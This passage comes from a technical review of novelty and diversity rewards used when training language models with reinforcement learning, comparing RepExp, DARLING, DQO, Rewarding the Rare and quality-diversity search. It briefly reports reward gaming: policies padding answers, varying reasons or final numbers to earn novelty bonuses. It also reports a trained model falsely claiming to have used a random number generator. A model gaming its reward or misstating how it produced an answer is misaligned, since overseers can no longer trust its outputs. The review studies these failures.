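In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the elliptical bonus in two ways and call the method RepExp. Before training a policy to optimize the bonus, they tested whether it picks useful responses.

For most of the tasks, a fixed model writes 6,400 answers to each problem. RepExp picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the answer with the largest elliptical bonus given those already picked. A checker looks only at the picked answers, and the score is how many it checks before finding a correct one. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved on random picking by more than 50% on two sets of maths problems, a set of programming problems and an arithmetic puzzle. RepExp reduces the number of answers that need checking, but the model still has to write the whole pool.

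RepExp computes its vectors from the language model itself, by averaging the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a response. This was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the final or next-to-last token. The average retains some information about the whole argument, whereas the final token's activations mainly serve to predict what comes next.

The benefit depended on the quality of the model and of the pool. Strong models gained nearly everywhere, while Qwen-2.5-0.5B gained nothing or got worse. The largest gains came on the hardest problems. RepExp no longer helped when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. They suspect incoherent answers look novel in the embedding but are no more likely to be correct.

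Selection may help most when candidates take a lot of work to check. In a test with a protein-generating model, RepExp reduced the average number of candidates checked before finding a plausible protein from 240.3 to 6.7. A protein counted as plausible if structure-prediction software gave it a high confidence score, which was a substitute for laboratory work.

Other researchers steer the writing itself. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, train a small network during generation to predict the language model's last-layer activations from its first-layer ones. The network learns from everything the model is currently writing, including parallel answers to the same problem. As in Sun and colleagues' CD-RLHF, a large prediction error counts as a sign of novelty. The method, ESamp, turns the predicted activations into token probabilities and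 adjusts the model's own:

new probability ∝ model's probability × (model's probability ÷ predicted probability)^β

If the model gives two tokens equal probability but the small network gives one four times the probability of the other, the default β of 0.25 makes the one the small network rates lower 1.41 times as likely as the other.

With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, ESamp's pass@8 was comparable to other sampling methods' pass@64. Results with Qwen2.5-7B were more modest. On the 2025 AIME, pass@16 rose from 30.3% to 31.7%, less than half a problem out of 30. Pass@64 also depended heavily on β. It was 40.0% at 0.1, 46.7% at 0.25 and 30.0% at 0.5. In creative writing, the average similarity between continuations fell only from 0.58 to 0.57, though the text became more fluent. ESamp adds under 5% to the computing time and leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy can't learn to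 exploit the measure.

### Training on the elliptical bonus

For training, Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus to the reward for correctness:

total reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) + 0.01 × elliptical bonus

Here Σ covers the eight rollouts for the current problem, including the one being scored, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. Σ is recomputed for each batch, so it doesn't include earlier answers. RepExp also subtracts the group's average vector first, so eight identical rollouts get no bonus. There is also no bonus if all eight are wrong, because giving one in that case lowered performance.

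A bonus with a weight of 0.01 hardly matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but like any bonus under GRPO, it determines the update when every answer is correct. RepExp probably has most of its effect on problems the model already solves every time, where it discourages the model from settling on a single solution.

The trained model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, needed far fewer samples than its GRPO counterpart to reach the same coverage. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@80 matched GRPO's pass@256, so GRPO needed 3.2 times as many samples. On the other two maths benchmarks, GRPO needed up to 13.4 times as many. The reward for improbable correct answers proposed by He and colleagues did slightly better than RepExp on the AIME with small numbers of samples, but RepExp did better beyond 64.

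Tuyls and colleagues used the same 30 AIME problems to choose which version of each model to keep and to test that version, so the scores are likely too high. The ranking may well hold, because every method had the same advantage. Computing the vectors required an extra pass through the original model, which made each training step take 1.37 times as long.

### New abilities or better access to old ones?

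Critics of reinforcement learning for reasoning argue that it mainly *sharpens* a model, making answers it could already produce more likely. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that their bonus may do more than this. For large k, GRPO lowered pass@k below the original model's, whereas RepExp preserved or raised it. They also sampled one answer per problem from each model and computed its likelihood under the original model. GRPO's answers were more likely than the original model's own, while RepExp's were less likely.

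The likelihood test doesn't establish a new ability, because odd wording lowers a text's likelihood just as a new idea does. It also covered all the sampled answers, including wrong ones.

Better pass@256 is stronger evidence of a new ability, but it can also result from making rare successes more common. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 2,000 tries. Its pass@256 is 12%, so a test with 256 samples will usually record a failure. If training raises the success rate to one in 200, pass@256 rises to 72%, and the problem will usually count as solved even though the original model could already solve it. To show a new ability, researchers would need problems that the original model fails over a very large number of samples and a trained model that solves them reliably. RepExp's results without training can't show a new ability either, since every answer it selects came from the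 original model.

Agents may also not need a novelty bonus to gain new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) examines agents that search for documents before answering. One version earned an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Rewarding only correct answers expanded what the agent could solve by more than adding the bonus did. The comparison was uneven because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, but reinforcement learning without the bonus was evidently enough for some expansion.

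RepExp does seem to show that a model can reach a wide range of solutions in fewer attempts. This is useful to someone who has a reliable checker and can run 80 attempts but not 256, whether or not the solutions are new to the model.

### What an embedding treats as different

General-purpose encoders learn to place texts on similar subjects close together. That suits a prompt such as "recommend a city", where people want answers about different subjects. But every solution to a maths problem is about the same triangle or the same equation, so the encoder has little basis for separating them.

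*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) compares 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 problems and finds that most cosine distances fall between 0.00 and 0.04. A reward based on such distances depends on very small differences, which GRPO may then magnify.

To find out where those differences come from, Lee and colleagues had 17 people judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then compared the judgements with two automatic measures, embedding distance and shared word pairs. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of set-up, such as restated conditions and answer formatting, which obscured differences in method in both measures. The median word overlap was 61%. Light edits, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, also distorted both measures, placing two versions of one approach further apart than two different approaches. In a later test on individual pairs, embedding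 distance did worse than shared word pairs for all three models that supplied the solutions.

Style also contributes to variety in open-ended tasks. In the DQO paper's small human study, people rated DQO's responses at least as diverse as the baseline's on all 18 prompts, so readers can see the variety. But GPT-4o-mini's stated reasons for judging the Dolly responses more diverse included lists, formatting and tone as well as content.

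Length and language can also move the vector. Padding shifts the average, as the licence text did in the earlier divisor example, which helps to explain why a DQO-trained model added irrelevant text to its answers. An English-only encoder will probably place a French translation far from the original, though a multilingual one may not. Some encoders also truncate long answers. DQO and GCPO both use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default reads only about the first 256 tokens, while GCPO's solutions can run to 8,192. *DRA-GRPO* avoids this truncation with an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens, but acknowledges that its method still assumes the embedding captures the relevant meaning.

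*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that embeddings are less superficial than this, because they place paraphrases close together and real changes of strategy far apart. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.57 between embedding distance and its own reward, which counts the points where a model's output signals a change of direction. But two automatic measures can correlate without either one tracking strategy. Comparing short segments, as this paper does, should reduce the problem of shared set-up. Yet *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) also compared segments, each giving one role's opinion, and dropped the measure because it was too sensitive to wording.

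*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) uses the same encoder as DQO. The safest reading of a greater distance in that paper is the literal one, that the texts are more spread out in the encoder's space. The distance is not a percentage of distinct strategies.

### Does a different encoder help?

The DQO paper reports that its method is robust to the choice of embedding model. It compares three encoders on each of four tasks, and the results are close. On GSM8K, pass@10 was 91.2%, 90.9% and 90.4%, and the share of distinct four-word sequences was between 0.39 and 0.42. The encoder mattered slightly more in summarization, where the reward model's average score ranged from 10.39 to 11.08.

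This supports a narrower claim than it seems to, because all the diversity scores in the comparison measure word overlap. They can't show whether one encoder led to new methods and another to new phrasing. The encoders are also all small, general-purpose models, so their similar results may reflect only shared weaknesses.

Lee and colleagues provide some support for that suspicion. They repeated their test with two other general-purpose encoders and two built for computer code. All four could usually tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but they did much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. The result was consistent across embedding models, and none of them measured strategy well.

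They also trained two models with DQO and counted approaches directly. A language model sorted each policy's correct solutions by approach, and its judgements agreed with people's on 85% of test pairs. The table gives the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions, and pass@1 on a separate set of competition problems.

| Training | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model | Pass@1, 3B model | Pass@1, 7B model |
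|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **2.30** | **1.96** | 15.2% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 | **27.8%** | **37.1%** |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 | 26.5% | 31.9% |

In the smaller model, DQO recovered about an eighth of the variety lost under GRPO. In the larger model, it ended with fewer approaches and solved fewer problems than GRPO. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DQO, whose paper recommends a reward model that reads the whole response, whereas this training relied on checking answers. Still, rewarding spread in embedding space did not reliably produce more ways of solving a problem. It is unclear whether RepExp would do better, since it uses the language model's own activations and Tuyls and colleagues did not count approaches.

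## What happens when only a difference in meaning or strategy is rewarded?

A designer can check whether two answers are the same instead of measuring how far apart they are. Outputs that say the same thing or use the same strategy form a *semantic class*, and an output gets a larger reward when its class is small. In principle, rewording an answer then adds no reward. Models trained this way have kept far more variety than models trained on quality alone, and they have usually solved more problems too. But the method depends on judging which outputs are the same, and the classifiers used for chat get about one pair in five wrong. Classes can also be narrow or broad, and rewarding different final answers teaches a different habit from rewarding different methods.

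### From classes to a reward

DARLING, the method that Li and colleagues compared with rewards for unusual word sequences, starts with a classifier that reads two responses to one prompt and decides whether they are equivalent. Its decisions sort the group of rollouts into classes, and the share of rollouts in other classes scales the reward:

reward = task reward × (other rollouts in different classes ÷ all other rollouts)

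Li and colleagues illustrate this with four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two resemble neither the bug jokes nor each other. A joke's share is the fraction of the other three jokes that it differs from, which is 2/3 for each bug joke and 3/3 for each of the others. If the reward model scored every joke at 0.9, the reward would be 0.6 for each bug joke and 0.9 for each of the others.

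For chat, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on human labels for 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs of answers that Zhang and colleagues labelled for NoveltyBench. Two answers are *functionally equivalent* if a user who has one would gain nothing from the other, as with two stories that have the same plot but different character names.

There were no such labels for maths, so Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label whether the solutions in each pair used different strategies, and trained a second classifier on those labels. Their instructions set a fairly low bar, since two solutions with the same general approach count as different if they diverge in an intermediate step crucial to the result.

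### What DARLING changed

The table shows the main chat results. Win rates are percentages on a general chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o, and distinct answers are counted out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | **5.49** |
| Llama-3.1-8B, win rate | 31.9 | 48.7 | **55.2** |
| Llama-3.3-70B, distinct answers | 2.95 | 2.31 | **4.26** |
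| Llama-3.3-70B, win rate | 44.6 | 73.3 | **80.4** |

The smaller model lost more than half its variety under ordinary training but none under DARLING. The larger model ended with more variety than it started with.

As with the four-word reward, much of the gain in quality (3.8 of the 8B model's 6.4 points) comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The gain in variety comes from the semantic reward, but that reward works much better without the division. With the division, the 8B model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. On a separate set of hard maths and coding prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 33.9%.

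The printed examples give a sense of what the extra classes contain. When asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet, without the thought process, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, each with a paragraph of reasons the user had asked it to leave out. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model chose 53 every time. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four replies it claimed to have used a random number generator, which it almost certainly didn't have. There is no matching sample from the GRPO-trained model, so it isn't clear whether the novelty reward or the reward model encouraged these claims.

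In competition maths, DARLING's average pass@128 was 7.62 points higher than GRPO's for a 4B model and 10.16 points higher for a 14B model. Pass@1 was higher by 3.51 and 1.90 points. The 14B model's 16-point gain on HMMT, the hardest contest, amounts to only about five problems. The result on OlympiadBench, which has many more problems, is more convincing. The 14B model's pass@128 on it fell from 73.8% to 71.6% under GRPO and rose to 76.4% under DARLING, a difference of about 33 problems between the two methods. Dropping the division can't explain this gain, because it made almost no difference to GRPO's maths scores in a test on the 4B model.

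A user who wants several options may not need a specially trained model. When Zhang and colleagues kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, three commercial models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. This doesn't help when many people each ask once and all get the same reply. People also don't always want variety. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone asking for the best car to buy may prefer a consistent answer.

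### Rewarding rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, group solutions into broader classes. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, they count two solutions that use the quadratic formula as the same strategy, even if one works through it line by line and the other jumps to the simplified fraction. They count factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) as a different strategy.

A larger model from the same family as the policy reads all eight rollouts for a problem at once and sorts them by strategy. For the 7B version of Qwen2.5, for example, the judge is the 72B version. Its instructions are stricter than DARLING's: solutions belong in different classes only if their overarching strategies are completely distinct, and differences in sub-steps don't count. The class size then scales the advantage that GRPO has already computed:

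new advantage = GRPO advantage ÷ (class size)^α

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary GRPO. Because the divisor is never less than 1, the method shrinks the updates for common strategies and does not enlarge those for rare ones.

It also shrinks the penalties for common mistakes, so its effect differs from DARLING's. Suppose the policy tries the quadratic formula six times and gets four right, and tries factoring twice and gets one right. The table shows the advantage for each attempt, with α set to 1 and DARLING's shares unchanged. DARLING doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

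| Attempt | Number | Ordinary GRPO | *Rewarding the Rare* | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, right | 4 | +0.77 | +0.13 | +0.04 |
| Formula, wrong | 2 | −1.29 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Factoring, right | 1 | +0.77 | +0.39 | +0.61 |
| Factoring, wrong | 1 | −1.29 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| **Total for the formula** | 6 | +0.52 | +0.09 | −0.36 |
| **Total for factoring** | 2 | −0.52 | −0.26 | **+0.36** |

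Ordinary GRPO favours the formula, which succeeded two times in three, over factoring, which succeeded one time in two. Dividing by class size turns each strategy's total into an average, so a rare strategy carries as much weight as a common one. But factoring still loses ground here, and the penalty for its one failure is three times that for a failure with the formula. DARLING rewards a right answer by factoring three times as much as one by the formula and treats all wrong answers alike, so factoring gains even though it was less reliable.

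The two methods also differ on problems the policy has mastered. When all eight answers are right, Hu and colleagues' method has no effect, because it only rescales advantages that are already zero. DARLING changes the rewards before GRPO compares them, so it still favours answers that use the rarer approach.

Hu and colleagues report pass@k averaged over all k up to a limit. With a limit of 64, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.131 on AIME problems before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with the strategy weight. Gains over GRPO were smaller in physics (0.228 to 0.236) and medicine (0.560 to 0.564). On the maths questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the method beat GRPO at every limit, but with a limit of 256 it only tied with the untrained model, at 0.291. The method probably preserves variety that GRPO would have destroyed, but there is less evidence that it adds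 any.

### Rewarding different final answers

Solutions can be grouped by their final answers without a judge to compare their meaning. Song and colleagues put two solutions in the same class if their answers are mathematically equivalent, which software can check. Even a large sample from the original model contained fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, so there are few enough classes to count.

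These classes group solutions by final answer, regardless of method. Factoring and the quadratic formula share a class because both give 2 and 3, but two uses of the formula fall into different classes if arithmetic slips lead to different answers. If a problem has only one right answer, every other class is wrong, so rewarding variety rewards the policy for giving wrong answers.

That can be useful on a problem the policy hasn't solved, because a wrong answer it has already tried is certain to fail again. It also counters a side effect of ordinary training. Song and colleagues found that the policy's behaviour narrowed even on unsolved problems, although GRPO learns nothing from groups of answers that are all wrong. They call this the transfer of diversity degradation, meaning that habits learned on solved problems spread to unsolved ones.

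Their batch method lowers a rollout's reward for every other rollout with the same answer. In groups of eight, it raised the average number of different answers on unsolved problems from 4.81 under GRPO to 5.39, while the average on solved problems stayed at 2.28. A version that instead gave a bonus of 1 for each unique answer brought no meaningful improvement.

The historical method, which rewards an answer less each time it recurs over the whole run, needed a similar correction. In its simplest form, it helped the policy solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test scores, perhaps because it kept rewarding the policy for returning to wrong answers. Song and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal while its count is below four and a negative one once its count passes four.

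A policy can exploit either comparison set. If its answers are judged against past answers, it could give the same neglected answer eight times in one batch and collect a high bonus for every copy. A policy judged only within the batch could repeat the same eight answers in every round and never try a ninth. Song and colleagues present these as extreme cases, and in their experiments historical and batch exploration seemed to support each other. DARLING and *Rewarding the Rare* also have the second problem, since both compare rollouts only with others in the same group.

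A model could also earn the bonus more simply, by reasoning as usual and writing a different number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the bonus can change only the reasoning that leads to the answer.

### Combining results with reasoning

In *VANE*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure novelty in both the outcome and the meaning of the reasoning behind it. Their method amplifies rare, high-quality solutions and penalizes reasoning that is diverse but wrong. They report that it worked for models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight benchmarks, including tasks unlike those in training.

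The penalty for unusual mistakes deliberately does what happened to the failed factoring attempt above. It should discourage a policy from producing bad methods just because they are unusual. But on a hard problem, a promising new approach may fail many times before it works, and the penalty could eliminate it before then. Song and colleagues' bonus for new answers has the opposite weakness, because it can reward a new wrong answer even if the idea behind it has no promise. The penalty therefore seems better suited to problems that the policy can already solve in some way, and the bonus to problems that it can't.

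| What defines a class | What earns more | What makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a reader (DARLING, chat) | another idea or recommendation | paraphrase, new names in an old plot |
| Approach or crucial step (DARLING, maths) | another method, or another key step within it | notation, wording |
| Overall strategy (*Rewarding the Rare*) | another plan, if it works | a clever shortcut within the usual plan |
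| Final answer (Song and colleagues) | another result, right or wrong | every difference in method |
| Result and reasoning (*VANE*) | a scarce, good solution | paraphrase, if the measure of meaning works |

Grouping answers into broad classes makes it harder to earn reward through cosmetic changes, but it misses small improvements that matter. If a judge compares only overall strategy, a proof that follows the standard plan but replaces its longest step with a two-line argument earns no extra reward. DARLING's maths classifier might reward that proof, but its lower threshold for counting answers as different also makes it more likely to reward algebra that is merely rearranged.

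### Who decides that two answers are the same?

Every chat result above depends on NoveltyBench's 1,100 labels. One member of Zhang and colleagues' team was responsible for the labelling, and the team doesn't report how often two people would agree, so the classifiers' accuracy is hard to interpret. A classifier that matches the labels 79% of the time is about as good as a person if people agree on only 80% of pairs, but poor if they agree on 98%.

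The 79% figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy in their main text but 71% in an appendix, both for 100 held-out pairs and with an F1 score (another measure of accuracy) of 0.811. That score is possible with 21 errors in 100 but not with 29, so 79% is probably right. But with only 100 pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. Li and colleagues' own chat classifier reached 78%. General-purpose models did worse, including GPT-4o when told to reason step by step.

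The maths classifier's higher accuracy, 89%, measures agreement with Llama's labels on 200 examples, not with people. If Llama mistakes new notation for a new strategy, the classifier scores higher by making the same mistake. Lee and colleagues' language-model judge agreed with people on 85% of pairs, which shows that a model can do this job fairly well. But it used a different prompt for a different task, so that figure doesn't apply here.

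Random classifier errors do limited damage. Suppose a classifier wrongly separates one in five equivalent pairs, and a policy gives the same answer eight times. On average, each copy seems to differ from 1.4 of the other seven and earns about 0.2 of the task reward instead of nothing. This adds noise but gives no copy a lasting advantage. Consistent errors are worse because the policy can learn to exploit them. If a classifier tends to separate answers whose explanations differ, the policy can repeat a recommendation and vary the reasons. The two Bellroy replies fit this pattern, though Li and colleagues regard them as meaningfully distinct because each gives its own rationale. The label is supposed to show whether a shopper gains anything from the second reply.

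Judges also apply different standards. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, GPT-4o-mini rated DQO's short stories as more diverse than the baseline's, mainly because the characters had different names and professions. Under NoveltyBench's definition, two stories that differ only in their characters' names would belong to the same class.

Even a single judge can apply different standards to different groups of solutions. Hu and colleagues ask their judge to state its classification criteria before it sorts each group, and in medicine they ask it to devise the classification system. It might therefore put two diagnoses in the same class when it sorts one group by type of evidence, but in different classes when it sorts the next by order of elimination. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified solutions would distort their reward, particularly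 on problems where strategies overlap.

The DQO paper compares its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with people on 18 prompts. For each prompt, both scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they considered DQO's four responses more diverse than the baseline's. The average scores were nearly identical, at 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.66 for people. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation calculated from its figures is only 0.41, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. On one prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave DQO 0.80, while people gave it 0.51, meaning they found DQO's and the baseline's responses about equally diverse.

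The judge and the people agreed that DQO was more diverse overall, but not on which prompts it was more diverse for. Overall agreement may be enough for comparing two finished models, but a training reward has to identify which responses to a particular prompt are different.

### Testing a model on the measure that trained it

DARLING's NoveltyBench score may also be inflated, because the classifier that supplied the reward and the separate one that counted distinct answers were trained on the same human labels. A policy can therefore raise its score by producing answers that the labelers would call different, or that both classifiers mistakenly count as different. The reward for unusual four-word sequences had no such advantage when it reached 3.59 distinct answers, so the choice of test may explain some of the gap between that and DARLING's 5.49.

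Other results don't depend on the labels. The maths checker doesn't use semantic classes, so higher pass@128 is real evidence that DARLING's variety was useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing, where the 8B model's rating was 905 with DARLING and 659 with GRPO. DARLING did best on originality and avoiding cliché compared with models of similar rating. The choice of judge makes this result more independent, although some of the gain may again come from dropping the division.

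Hu and colleagues instead measured variety by comparing a model's solutions with human ones. They collected several published solutions to each of 20 difficult AIME problems, grouped those with the same core idea into one method, and counted how many of these methods appeared among the model's correct answers in 32 attempts. On one geometry problem, the original model found two of the five human methods and the trained model found all five. On a counting problem, the original model found one of the four methods and the trained model found three.

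Across the 20 problems, the trained model covered more methods than the model before reinforcement learning on four and the same number on sixteen. If the two models were equally good, the trained one would still do better on all four untied problems by chance one time in sixteen. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding rare strategies, because it didn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

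## What would it mean to reward new behaviour instead of new text?

A designer can reward what a program or agent does when it runs and ignore how its text reads. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, tried this long before language models could write code. In one of their mazes, searching for new behaviour reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while searching directly for the goal reached it in three. Such results depend on the *behaviour descriptor*, the chosen summary of what an agent or program did. The evidence from language models is more limited, partly because several methods meant to find new behaviour still measure text.

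### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe *novelty search*, which drops the task reward altogether. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, they used the point where it stopped.
2. Run a new candidate and find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
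3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those k neighbours.
4. Add it to the archive if the score passes a threshold, and breed the next candidates from the highest scorers.

In the maze, distance is squared, so a robot that stops 1 unit from each of its nearest neighbours scores 1, and one that stops 10 units from each scores 100. The archive keeps the search from returning to places it has already covered.

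Ignoring the goal helps when the route to it is deceptive. A small neural network controls each robot, and ordinary selection favours the robots that finish closest to the goal. In the hard maze, dead ends run close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it, so ordinary selection breeds robots that get stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search soon has enough robots that stop there and starts to favour those that stop elsewhere, including partway along the real route.

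| What selection favours | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| New stopping points | 40 of 40 | **39 of 40** |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the paper reports four successes for selection for closeness instead of three.) Random selection did poorly, which shows that novelty search does more than explore at random. In the medium maze, novelty search also needed only a third as many trials as selection for closeness.

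The same held for a simulated two-legged robot, where the descriptor was the robot's position at each second of a 15-second trial. Novelty search first rewards falling over in new ways, but once those run out, the robot has to stay up to do anything new. Robots selected for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance.

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could then score as novel by stopping at new points in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code is probably more like the open maze, because endlessly many programs do something new but useless.

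### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search also has no reason to improve a behaviour once it has found it. *Quality-diversity search* adds that reason by looking for the best example of each kind of behaviour. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a measure of performance and a few dimensions of interest, then divides those dimensions into cells. For robots, the measure might be speed and the dimensions height and weight. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

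1. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of the solution in it.
2. Test the copy to find its performance and the cell it belongs to.
3. Put it in that cell if the cell is empty or if it outperforms the current occupant, which it replaces.

A tall robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second keeps its place even if a short one moves at 2, because they occupy different cells. Novelty counts only for the first robot in a cell, and after that only a better performer can replace the occupant. This also limits the harm from a useless novelty, which keeps its cell only until something better of the same kind is found.

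The dimensions don't have to describe anything the user wants more of. Mouret and Clune expect the search to also find a better overall solution, because an altered copy of one cell's solution may be the best yet for another cell. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

MAP-Elites stores its discoveries separately from whatever produces them. A language model in training stores them only in its weights, so an update that favours one solution can erase another. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a remedy on ModeBench by storing one example of each correct solution and retraining the model on all of them. This method is closer to MAP-Elites than most novelty bonuses are.

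### The descriptor does the work

Two robots can stop at the same point after taking different routes. A descriptor based on the final position treats them as the same, while one based on the full path treats the second route as new. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors in the hard maze:

| Descriptor | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | solved in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average |
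| Position at 200 moments along the path | no significant loss of performance |
| Final square on a 4 × 4 grid | solved after about 117,000 trials on average |
| Final distance from the goal | solved in 11 of 40 runs |

The behaviour descriptor can evidently be much too detailed or rather crude and still work, but it works less well when it treats behaviours that lead to different places as the same. If it records only distance from the goal, it can't distinguish a robot stuck in a dead end from one equally far away on the real route, so the second may not count as new once the first has been seen.

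It is surprising that describing behaviour by the robot's full path worked, because a robot could earn endless novelty by wobbling. Lehman and Stanley attribute this success to their method starting with tiny networks and enlarging them gradually, so that simple behaviours come before erratic ones. A pretrained language model can behave erratically from the start, so a very detailed descriptor is probably riskier for language models.

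For a coding model, the choice of descriptor matters even more. Suppose the task is to report whether a list contains a repeated item, and the policy's usual program compares every pair of items. The table shows, for each of four other programs, which descriptors would count it as new.

| Program | Text | Outputs on tests | Algorithm | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same loops with every name and comment changed | **new** | same | same | same |
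| The same loops, but skipping the last item | nearly the same | **new**, because wrong | same | nearly the same |
| The same loops after a one-second pause | nearly the same | same | same | **new** |
| Store each item in a hash set and stop at a repeat | **new** | same | **new** | **new** |

Only the last program is worth finding. A descriptor based on outputs would miss it. This task has one right output for each list, so all correct programs behave identically on the tests and only wrong ones can be rewarded as novel. Outputs make a better descriptor when an input has many right outputs, as in the earlier task of returning any divisor.

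Rewarding differences in running time would reward the hash set, but it would also reward a program that only adds a pause. Counting operations at several list lengths would be harder to game. On a list of 1,000 different items, the usual program makes 499,500 comparisons and the hash set needs 1,000 lookups. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the comparisons but only doubles the lookups. Adding a pause changes neither count, though adding pointless loops still would.

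An embedding of the code is easier to compute, and small edits change it fairly little. *CreativeBench* (2026) reports that renaming one variable moved a program's embedding by a cosine distance of 0.0008 and adding a short comment moved it by 0.0075, while solutions by different models to the same task were 0.081 apart on average. But comments that lengthened a text from 184 to 801 characters moved its embedding by 0.033, or 41% of that average, and a policy in training could add much longer comments.

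The opposite error, treating similar text as similar behaviour, is just as likely. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions for different behaviours are likely to have much in common, although people expect widely spread behaviours to come from widely spread designs. Two excellent programs may likewise share nearly all their text and do different things.

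### Filtering programs during a search

Several recent systems use a language model to rewrite programs, then test the new versions and keep the good ones for further rewriting. Because these systems don't change the model's weights, they show whether novelty helps a search but not what a model would learn from being rewarded for novelty.

ShinkaEvolve, by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), uses novelty twice. When it chooses a program to rewrite, it multiplies each program's performance score by 1 ÷ (1 + number of earlier rewrites), so a program that has been rewritten four times gets a fifth of the weight of an equally good one that has never been rewritten. It also compares each new program's embedding with those of stored programs. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards it if not.

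ShinkaEvolve's main test was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After testing about 150 programs, it found a better packing than AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's earlier system. In an ablation on this task, the embedding filter improved results substantially over no filter, and adding the language-model judge helped only a little more. Because the filter runs before the program does, it avoids testing near-copies but can compare only the programs' text.

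*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) found no such benefit in a broader test, which added filters of this kind to 12 simple search procedures on five tasks. The table gives the average best score on three of the tasks (higher is better).

| What the filter rejects | Circle packing | Route through 100 cities | Writing a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **2.44** | **−1719** | **0.53** |
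| Similarity above 0.95 | 2.19 | −1777 | 0.53 |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 2.34 | −1775 | 0.52 |
| Above 0.95, if a judge agrees | 2.33 | −1744 | 0.53 |
| Above 0.8, if a judge agrees | 2.26 | −1735 | 0.51 |
| Exact duplicates | 2.04 | −1721 | 0.52 |

Across all five tasks, the only improvement over using no filter was 0.3%, from one filter on a scheduling problem. On circle packing, the averages are too uncertain to show that the filters did harm, and the filters barely raised diversity, from 0.26 to 0.27. On the route problem, the two plain similarity filters made results about 3% worse. The conflict with ShinkaEvolve's ablation may come from differences in the rest of the system, since a filter that helps one search procedure can hinder another.

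Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the quality of roughly the first 15 programs was a better predictor of success. Spending part of the budget on independent attempts and starting the search from the best of them improved three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve, by 2–21%. They suggest that variety helps a search that has settled on poor programs but hinders one that has already found good ones. It is hard to tell which is the case while the search is running. These results don't count against behavioural novelty itself, because every filter in the comparison measured text.

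### Scoring a set of attempts together

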